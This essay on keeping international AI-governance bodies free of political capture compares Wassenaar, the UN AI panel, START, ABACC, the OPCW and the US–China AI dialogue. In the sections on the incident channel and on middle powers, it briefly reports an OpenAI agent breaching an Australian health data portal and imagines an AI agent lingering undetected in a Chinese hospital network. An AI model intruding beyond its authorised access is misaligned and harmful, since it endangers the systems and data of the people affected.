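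That worked well enough for about 25 years. Members regularly updated the lists, and in 2013 they added technology for breaking into computers. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked many of the proposed updates, according to Western governments. The members' interests had moved much further apart, though the membership and the voting rule were the same. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't check what reasons Russia gave. Russia had an obvious motive not to help improve Western export controls, because it was a target of them.

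Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls acted without Russia's agreement. In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines. Over the next two years Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States introduced closely matching national controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. The American rule, published in September 2024, removed licence requirements for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. In 2025 the EU added many of the items blocked in Wassenaar to its common control list.

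The Russian veto delayed these controls without preventing them. It also moved the decisions to a smaller, less diverse group that has no charter or formal vote and gives the United States more influence. India, Mexico and South Africa belong to Wassenaar but were not among the countries coordinating the new controls, so they lost a say over rules that might affect what they could buy. A veto in an AI allocator could have the same result if the main chip suppliers could make their own arrangements.

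### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly can break this kind of deadlock by voting. It prefers consensus but usually needs only a majority of the members that vote for or against. In September 2026, objections from the United States and a few other countries stopped it from adopting a declaration on pandemics by consensus. It adopted the text in October by 153 votes to 3, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

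Russia can't block the Assembly either. In 2024 an Assembly committee approved a text on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. These texts are easy to pass partly because they aren't binding.

Agreement is harder to reach on money. The UN's budget committee customarily seeks consensus, and in March 2026 it ended a five-week session without agreeing on urgent measures for a cash crisis. According to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026), members owed a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Guterres had warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. Developing countries blamed late documents for the delay and wanted more time, so disagreement was probably not the only cause.

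The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report based on existing research. They have no power to test a model or restrict a training run.

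According to AP, Guterres said the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. The founding resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality, and the panel includes two American and two Chinese experts. Guterres submitted the names as a single list for a three-year term.

The United States then asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. If the appointments had needed unanimity, the United States alone could have blocked them.

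The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised its selection as "non-transparent". She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and would work with like-minded countries instead.

That is a real risk in an assembly where authoritarian governments have many votes, and China did try to influence the panel's agenda. It urged the experts to make capacity-building a core issue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. But it did so in public, and many developing countries want the same thing. Chinese experts hold only two of the panel's 40 seats, and the panel has no authority over AI. A group of like-minded countries would probably decide faster, but the United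 States could dominate it more easily.

Ukraine's objection was narrower. It supported the panel but abstained because of one member, the Russian AI-governance expert Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that his close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the vote was on a single list, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39 experts. A single list prevents governments from blocking individual scientists they dislike, but it also protects any member who does have a conflict. The United Kingdom suggested a partial remedy, asking the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

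### Can the panel be non-political?

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" control AI systems and the resources they need. The panel's report warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over AI, and it favours a Global AI Fund that the UN would help organise.

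McNeil argues that nobody can carry out the panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", because how a country should build computing capacity or attract investment is a political question, and so is which risks deserve attention. He thinks the panel has also made a political choice by treating the spread of AI as desirable and favouring a fund that may depend on contributions from large technology companies. He argues that this could deepen the dependence the panel warns about.

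McNeil is right that choosing priorities involves values, and that recommending a fund goes beyond summarising research. A UN advisory body had proposed a global AI fund in 2024, so the panel may have adopted its host's plans, although it could have reached the same conclusion independently. But McNeil objects to any value judgement, and scientists can try to make such judgements without regard to alliances. For example, they could report the concentration of chips in the same terms whichever country held them. The mandate is achievable in that limited sense, and McNeil quotes nothing to suggest that the panel favoured one bloc's account of the evidence.

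### The International AI Safety Report

An older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, gives governments less power over who writes it. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the United Kingdom provides the secretariat.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
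| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair assembles the writers; governments nominate advisers |
| Who controls the text | The panel's members | The chair and the writers, after comments from the advisers |

About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The advisers could criticise a draft but not veto it. The 2024 interim edition included an Irish adviser's complaint that its language was too bleak. A committee that needed unanimity would probably have softened the wording until he agreed.

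The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report was published in February 2026 even though the United States declined to support it. Taking diverse advice without giving the advisers a veto avoided both paralysis and, as far as outsiders can tell, control by one bloc. The disadvantage is that readers have to trust the judgement of the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the independence of a project with a British secretariat, and governments that doubt either have no vote on them.

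In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate assessments. The UN would lead a broad one that many countries would regard as legitimate, and independent experts would produce another on the risks of advanced AI. They reasoned that a single process would struggle to be politically inclusive, scientifically rigorous and fast enough for AI all at once.

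What has happened since roughly matches their advice. Having two assessments also makes political pressure easier to notice, because readers can ask why one omits a risk that the other describes as serious. However, a government that dislikes one report can now cite the other, and because the reports differ in scope, each team has an innocent explanation for leaving something out.

### Blocs and the vote of November 2026

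In November 2026 the UN's economic and financial committee voted on a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue. According to a UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), 79 countries voted for it, 57 against, and 47 abstained. Russian reports, including 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 countries, close to the totals in other votes at the meeting.

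Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft resolution on AI. Its supporters included China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The draft backed a role for the UN in discussing non-military AI and called for respect for human rights. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media, adds that the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

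The EU, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had welcomed the panel in February, but they opposed this text supporting it. The EU said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed the Western arguments as pretexts for delay.

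The procedural complaints may be genuine, but one vote can't show whether the same governments would have supported the same words from a different sponsor. Russia had opposed the 2024 text on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored, but that text covered a different subject. The outcome also depended on the voting rule. The Russian draft won 58 per cent of the votes for and against, enough for a simple majority, but it would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 votes in favour.

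If members vote in fixed blocs, a long membership list exaggerates how diverse a body is. Political scientists often measure fragmentation with the effective number of parties, which also works for blocs:

effective number = 1 ÷ (the sum of each bloc's squared share of the votes)

For example, a board might have 40 members with one vote each, of whom 20 always vote together, another 15 always vote together and five decide for themselves. As in the earlier voting example, a bloc that always votes together has the power of one large member, so the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and five of 0.025 each. Their squares add up to about 0.394, which gives an effective number of about 2.5. Adding ten new members to the largest bloc would raise the membership to 50 but lower the effective number to about 2.2.

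Some UN votes do look like this. In 2024 the same committee approved a text on international trade by 129 votes to 2, with 47 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. In 2026 the vote on trade was 134 to 3, again with 47 abstentions. The totals don't show who abstained, but they suggest most governments had settled positions.

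The AI vote was less predictable. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members and often speaks through one representative. The Russian draft won 79 votes, some from outside the group, so more than 50 of the group's members did not support it. Paraguay voted against, as it had in February. Mexico, which does not belong to the group, voted in favour but called for respecting the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

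Countries that make up their own minds matter most in a divided body, because neither camp can win without them. Many of them have the least money and the fewest specialists. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the funds that poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. If these countries can't afford to attend or to study the evidence, they may follow a bloc's advice, and the body will be less diverse than its membership list suggests.

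## Would a bilateral United States–China agreement avoid capture?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the compute a world body could hope to govern, without unaligned members whose votes each country might try to buy. Wasil and colleagues compared multilateral and bilateral security agreements. Bodies that rely on consensus can deadlock, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did after 2022. Bilateral treaties, such as the START series on American and Russian nuclear weapons, can avoid deadlock but may break down when the two countries clash over another issue.

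The START commissions also decided by consensus, so the contrast is limited. Agreement between two governments is easier only because there are fewer to persuade. Suppose each member of a body would accept nine proposals in ten, independently of the others. Two members would agree on 81 per cent of proposals, ten members on 35 per cent and 30 members on 4 per cent. But two rivals that each accepted only half of proposals would agree on 25 per cent, less than the ten-member body.

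### Two vetoes

If a two-member body weighted votes by compute, the United States would decide everything and China would have no reason to join. In practice, each side would insist on a veto, which gives them equal voting power regardless of how many chips each owns. The United States could still use its lead in compute to bargain for better terms, or threaten to leave, but it could not get the body to adopt a criterion that China rejected.

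Countries outside the agreement have no such protection. In the earlier example of a 30-member body, a finding that a model had failed a safety test could pass only with the votes of unaligned countries that cared about the evidence. The result changes if the rivals A and B are the only members.

| Whose model failed the test | If the finding is accurate | If the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's | A blocks it | A blocks it |
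| B's | B blocks it | B blocks it |
| An unaligned country's | It passes only if A and B both want it to | It passes if A and B both want it to |

The United States and China can never jointly rule against themselves, but they can rule against a third country's model on bad evidence, and both may have companies that compete with that model's developer. A treaty that openly binds only its two parties isn't captured. Capture becomes a concern if the two countries call their compute ceiling or model test a world safety standard and use their control of chips to enforce it on everyone else.

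The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference that they co-chaired. The final treaty allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons and forbade all other members from acquiring any. The other governments won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. But almost every other country eventually joined, and the treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so rules that two powers write for their own benefit can still help others.

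### How START worked, and how it stopped

START I, which came into force in 1994, allowed each side to inspect the other's sites, sometimes at short notice. Foreign inspectors stayed at certain facilities day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. New START, which replaced the earlier agreements in 2011, dropped the permanent presence at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest the reasons were cost and greater trust between the two countries.

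New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. A check on warheads went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors flew in at short notice and named the base only after they had landed.
2. Staff at the base told them how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
3. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.
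4. If the count did not match, either government could raise the matter in a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts.

The commission for START I, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, met in private and needed both sides' agreement for any decision. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two sides resolved their disputes over the treaty through the commission and ordinary diplomacy.

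This procedure left little room for political criteria. Counting warheads takes little judgment, and a government that invented a violation could expect the other to do the same. Inspectors counting chips in a data centre would have a similar task. The method would work much less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the two sides would also have to agree on how to grade the results.

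New START's inspections ended because of the war in Ukraine, not because anyone had shown them to be inaccurate. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the treaty's commission last met in October 2021. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty, and the following month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June.

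The State Department's finding was one party's judgment of the other, and Russia had long complained that the United States had not properly converted some bombers and submarine launchers. Because the commission was no longer meeting, nobody could settle either claim. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called for a new treaty instead, and the two governments had not negotiated one when the old one expired.

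A multilateral inspectorate can lose access too, as the IAEA did in Iran, but the agency kept its staff, records and board. When the United States and Russia stopped cooperating, they had no separate organisation to continue the work.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each had a partly secret nuclear programme and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they considered it unfair. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's commission, and inspectors from each country visit the other's sites.

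The two countries and ABACC also signed an agreement with the IAEA that December. The IAEA sends its own inspectors, who coordinate with ABACC's but have to reach their own conclusions. If Argentina and Brazil agreed to overlook each other's violations, the IAEA could still report them to its board. If the IAEA treated one of them unfairly, the neighbour's inspectors would have evidence of their own.

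ABACC's inspections have also continued while the presidents of Brazil and Argentina were openly hostile to each other, first Jair Bolsonaro and Alberto Fernández, then their successors, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei. But these were quarrels between politicians, and neither country was arming the other's enemy in a war. Brazil and Argentina had also begun to reconcile in the 1980s, before they created the agency, so ABACC may be better evidence that former rivals can keep up mutual inspections than that inspections can end a rivalry.

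Both governments in the partnership have declined to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access, a weakness one would expect from the table of two vetoes. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, agreed to accept the ABACC arrangement as an alternative when members consider selling the most sensitive equipment. Supporters say that two sets of inspectors are a good substitute. A sceptic could reply that the two neighbours both want to keep outsiders at a distance and have helped each other do so. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its new uranium centrifuges, citing commercial secrets, and Brazil and the agency settled on a partial view.

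The United States and China could copy the cross-inspections, but they would have trouble finding a third partner. The UN's panel cannot test models, and the network of testing institutes does not include China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not agree on any follow-up. The current series of talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their "first dialogue on AI" during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

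Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the White House set no starting date for the channel and that it remained unclear which incidents would count and what information each side would share (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

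The two governments describe the arrangement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the arrangement an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The governments also count the meetings differently, since the American side described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

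| | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Inter-governmental dialogue on AI |
| First meeting | Due in November 2026 | Held in September 2026, during trade talks |
| Purpose | To guard against shared risks and misunderstandings | AI "for good and for all", and stable relations |
| Place in world governance | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of the technology | The UN should be the main channel |

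If the United States and China ever wrote a common rule, China would have a reason to take it to the UN, and the United States would have one to keep it bilateral.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is much less than testing a model together or accepting each other's results. He had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

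Compute is not among the announced topics, and the United States has continued to make decisions about it alone. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

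After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also seems hard to verify, because there is no obvious equivalent of the warheads that START's inspectors could count.

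United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. There seems to have been no public confirmation by 28 November that it took place. The two governments may just have been slow to announce it, but it is uncertain whether they met the November deadline.

### What could go wrong with the incident channel

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into a website in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two governments to concentrate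 on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Political criteria could influence whether a government decides that an incident meets the threshold for reporting. If an American company discovered that its AI agent had been inside a Chinese hospital's network overnight without doing visible damage, officials in Washington could report it at once, or decide that it fell below the threshold because trade talks were due the following week. China would face the same temptation. Each government alone would assess its own incidents, and the other would learn of a concealed one only if it detected the intrusion itself.

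Disputes between the two countries have interrupted their official channels before. In August 2022 China suspended several military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protect sensitive information well.

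The AI dialogue is also tied to trade. The same two officials lead both sets of talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This link could help keep both sides in the talks, since each would lose something by walking out. It also makes it easy to exchange concessions on safety for concessions on tariffs, and the dialogue has no rules yet to prevent that.

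Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in a panel discussion that September's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, the two governments are far from an agreement that anyone could capture.

### Two first, others later?

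The strongest reason to begin with the United States and China is that no agreement on frontier AI would work without them. They would have to share fewer secrets with fewer people than in a wider agreement, and they could test verification methods on each other before asking other countries to accept them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a bilateral agreement could borrow from START, while a wider one could give the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes. Trager, Kreps and Harack's plan also allows for a small start.

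In climate talks, this approach has gone both badly and well. In 2009 the United States settled the text of the Copenhagen Accord with China, India, Brazil and South Africa in the last hours of a conference of more than 190 countries. Several excluded governments objected, and the conference only "took note" of the text. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced targets for their own emissions and left other countries to set theirs. A year later almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement. Many other things had changed by then, but governments are probably more willing to follow two powers that have already bound themselves than to sign a text that a few countries wrote for everyone.

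The START treaties are a less encouraging precedent. In more than 30 years, no other nuclear power joined them. The first Trump administration pressed China to join talks on a successor, but China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. A country that was catching up in AI might likewise refuse a limit that the leading countries had set for themselves after already exceeding it.

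Middle powers could object that they would have to enforce the agreement without a vote on it. A US–China limit on compute would work only if other countries, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, controlled what ASML and TSMC sold. Middle powers would also be exposed to AI accidents. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. A channel between the United States and China would not oblige anyone to warn Australia.

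Developing countries fear that their access to compute will become something the United States and China bargain over. The American rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report on the news site Head Topics. The rule targets China's use of data centres in those countries. If Washington later relaxed it in return for Chinese purchases of American soybeans, a Malaysian data centre could gain or lose customers because of a deal Malaysia had no part in.

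China would find this criticism awkward, because it has promised developing countries a say through the UN and WAICO. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) describes a September press briefing at which a reporter asked whether the new dialogue marked a shift towards the American model and whether two countries were enough to govern AI. Guo restated China's support for the UN and called the dialogue one important pathway, but did not say how other countries could join.

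## Which safeguards keep political criteria out, and what do they cost?

Countries with no vote in a US–China deal, or too few votes in a larger body, would have to rely on safeguards in the rules. These tend to fail wherever a powerful member still has to agree to something, such as an appointment, a payment or a site visit.

| Safeguard | Route of control it narrows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published allocation formula | Favours to individual applicants | Disputes over the inputs; little room for unusual cases |
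| Separate tester and allocator | Pressure on the tester to deliver chips | Delay; the allocator may ignore the test |
| Replication by rival institutes | Altered scores and one-sided grading | Access to models; exposure of test methods |
| Published reasons and appeals | Unexplained refusals | Time; disclosure of sensitive evidence |
| Reverse voting | Blocking by a minority | Mistakes are hard to stop |
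| Protected terms | Threats to dismiss or not renew staff | Bad managers are harder to remove |
| Compulsory funding | Threats to cut or redirect money | Tighter budgets; members may not pay |

### When chips depend on a test result

Some proposals tie chips to a verdict, such as the certification of national regulators. The effect on the tester is easiest to see with a model test. The imaginary applicant for 60,000 chips might have to show that its leading model helps with no more than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, when the model actually helps with 22. Suppose a pass is worth $10 million to the government in reputation and the chips are worth another $500 million. Pressure on the graders has a one-in-five chance of turning the fail into a pass. The government's expected gain from applying pressure is:

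expected gain = chance that pressure works × value of a pass

| Arrangement | Chance that pressure works | Value of a pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result does not affect chips | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Only a pass brings the chips | 20% | $510 million | $102 million |
| A separate allocator treats the result as one ground among several | 20% | $210 million | $42 million |
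| Only a pass brings the chips, and two of three institutes must pass the model | 10.4% | $510 million | $53 million |
| Separate allocator and three institutes | 10.4% | $210 million | $22 million |

Tying the chips to the test result makes pressuring the graders 51 times as valuable, although the test is the same. The applicant's rivals would also gain more from a fail, so the graders could face pressure from both sides.

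The separate allocator also considers chip security and export controls, so passing the test raises the applicant's chance of getting the chips by 40 percentage points instead of guaranteeing them. That cuts the reward for influencing the tester by more than half, but it gives the government a second office to lobby.

With three institutes, pressure has to work on at least two. If it has a 20 per cent chance of working on each, the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent. This assumes that the institutes are independent. If all three use the same automatic scorer, one change to the scorer could alter every verdict. If the institutes come from rival states, and the applicant's ally always passes the model while its rival always fails it, the third institute decides alone and the chance returns to 20 per cent. Rival institutes are therefore more useful for exposing disagreements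 than for voting. If they had to publish the answers they graded differently, where security allows, outside experts could examine the two answers that mattered.

The rule could also avoid a sharp cut-off. If the country lost 5 per cent of its chips for each task above 20, the two disputed answers would reduce its allocation by 6,000 chips instead of 60,000. However, a country whose model had failed would still receive 54,000.

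Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should cover only the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined. On that principle, a test of one model is a weak basis for deciding a country's whole chip supply, because the same chips could run other models.

### Separating the test from the decision

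For genetically modified crops, the European Union gives risk assessment to the European Food Safety Authority and the decision to authorise each product to the European Commission, acting with committees of member governments. In April 2026 the United States complained that the Commission had authorised only two products that year. It asked for final approval of every product that had completed its scientific assessment, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

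The United States exports these crops, so it is not a neutral critic, but it could point to the delay because the assessment and the decision are separate. If one European office had done both, a government that disliked the crops might have pressed it to find a risk. Separating the two makes political decisions easier to see, as it did at the IAEA, but does not prevent them.

A tester that only advises may also have too little influence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators of AI companies can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. Kalkar and colleagues nevertheless want evaluators to apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than choose which risks call for regulation. An international body could combine these ideas by requiring the allocator to explain in writing any departure from a test result.

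### Repeating the test elsewhere

The outside laboratories that analyse the OPCW's samples must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference. In these tests, the laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know.

An AI body could send every institute the same set of model answers, including some for which a mixed panel had already agreed grades, and publish how closely each institute's grades matched the panel's. The answers should not reveal whose model produced them, or an institute could grade carefully in this proficiency test and leniently when it evaluated an ally's model. The test would catch biased grading but not a biased choice of tasks, so the institutes would have to agree on the tasks beforehand.

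The main obstacle is access. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. They cite reports of developers restricting information about their models and giving evaluators very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges, but disputes over publishing findings have already raised doubts about those evaluators' independence. A rival government's institute would probably get worse terms.

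Replication would therefore begin with downloadable models, many of which are Chinese. The Chinese government could fairly object if the body accepted a single friendly institute's result for closed American models.

### Formulas

A published formula limits favours by letting any applicant calculate what it should have received. The IDA, the World Bank's arm for poor countries, divides most of its money using a formula based mainly on population and a performance rating by Bank staff. In recent years the formula has cubed the rating, so a country rated 10 per cent higher gets about 33 per cent more money (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

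The formula may be one reason why Kaja and Werker found no significant favouritism towards board members at IDA. But it also gives anyone who wants to help a country a reason to manipulate its rating, since a small increase is enough. That would be much easier if the rating depended on one manager instead of the hundreds of staff Denly describes.

Members can also bias a formula when they write it, as Intelsat's founders did by counting long domestic telephone calls. An AI allocator might base its formula on population, the number of researchers or existing data centres, and each would favour different countries. Weighting existing data centres heavily would favour the countries that already had the most compute.

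No simple formula can measure the risk that a buyer will pass chips to an army, so the body would need a security exception. A dominant bloc could use that exception to refuse countries it disliked. Members could limit this abuse by requiring evidence each time the body used it and publishing how often the body refused each group of countries.

### Reasons and appeals

The World Trade Organization has detailed rules for explaining its rulings. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a panel of usually three people hears a complaint. Citizens of the countries in the dispute cannot serve on the panel unless both sides agree. The panel sends the two governments a draft, and its final report must discuss their objections. A government that objects to the final report must give written reasons.

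These steps take time. The WTO's target is nine months from the creation of a panel to a decision, or 12 with an appeal. An applicant for chips might win after a year and find the chips out of date, so an AI body would need a faster procedure or a provisional allocation during the appeal.

An international body would also have to protect secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an AI company publish a summary of each important decision, showing who made it and whether anyone challenged it, while an outside supervisor reads the full record. The company could classify the record's contents but never its existence. An international body could do the same. A country whose request was refused might not see the intelligence against it, but it would know that the refusal had a secret reason, and a security-cleared reviewer from an unaligned country could check that reason.

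### Reverse voting

Under reverse voting, a decision stands unless a large majority votes to stop it. The most striking example is the OPCW's challenge inspection, which one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand anywhere on another's territory. Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure.

1. A government sends its request, with evidence, to the Executive Council and the director-general.
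2. If the request is in order, preparations start immediately. The target gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the target cannot vote.
4. The target may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, but it must give enough access to settle the question.
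5. The council reviews the report afterwards and, if the request was abusive, considers charging the accuser some of the costs.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on a 41-member council, so even a dominant bloc would need broad support to protect an ally. Eleven governments are enough to keep an inspection going, or nine if both the accuser and the target sit on the council. If the council instead had to approve each inspection by a two-thirds vote, 14 governments could block one.

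No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although the secretariat must still be ready for one, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). An article in a national security law journal, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

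A government may hesitate to request an inspection because it would have to reveal intelligence, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and might face a request in return. The secretariat may not start an investigation itself (OPCW, 2025). Reverse voting prevents members from blocking an inspection, but a government still has to request one. An AI body could avoid this weakness by scheduling tests automatically, for example whenever a developer announced a model above a certain size.

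### The WTO's empty appeal court

Members have a harder time blocking action at the WTO than at the OPCW. They can stop a panel's ruling only by consensus, and the same rule covers most other steps in a dispute.

1. If a government asks for a panel and another objects, the request returns at a later meeting. The panel then goes ahead unless there is a consensus against it.
2. The panel's report takes effect within 60 days unless a party appeals or there is a consensus against it.
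3. Three of the seven members of the Appellate Body, the appeal court, review the legal questions. Their ruling also takes effect unless there is a consensus against it.
4. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with trade measures of equal value, again unless there is a consensus against it.

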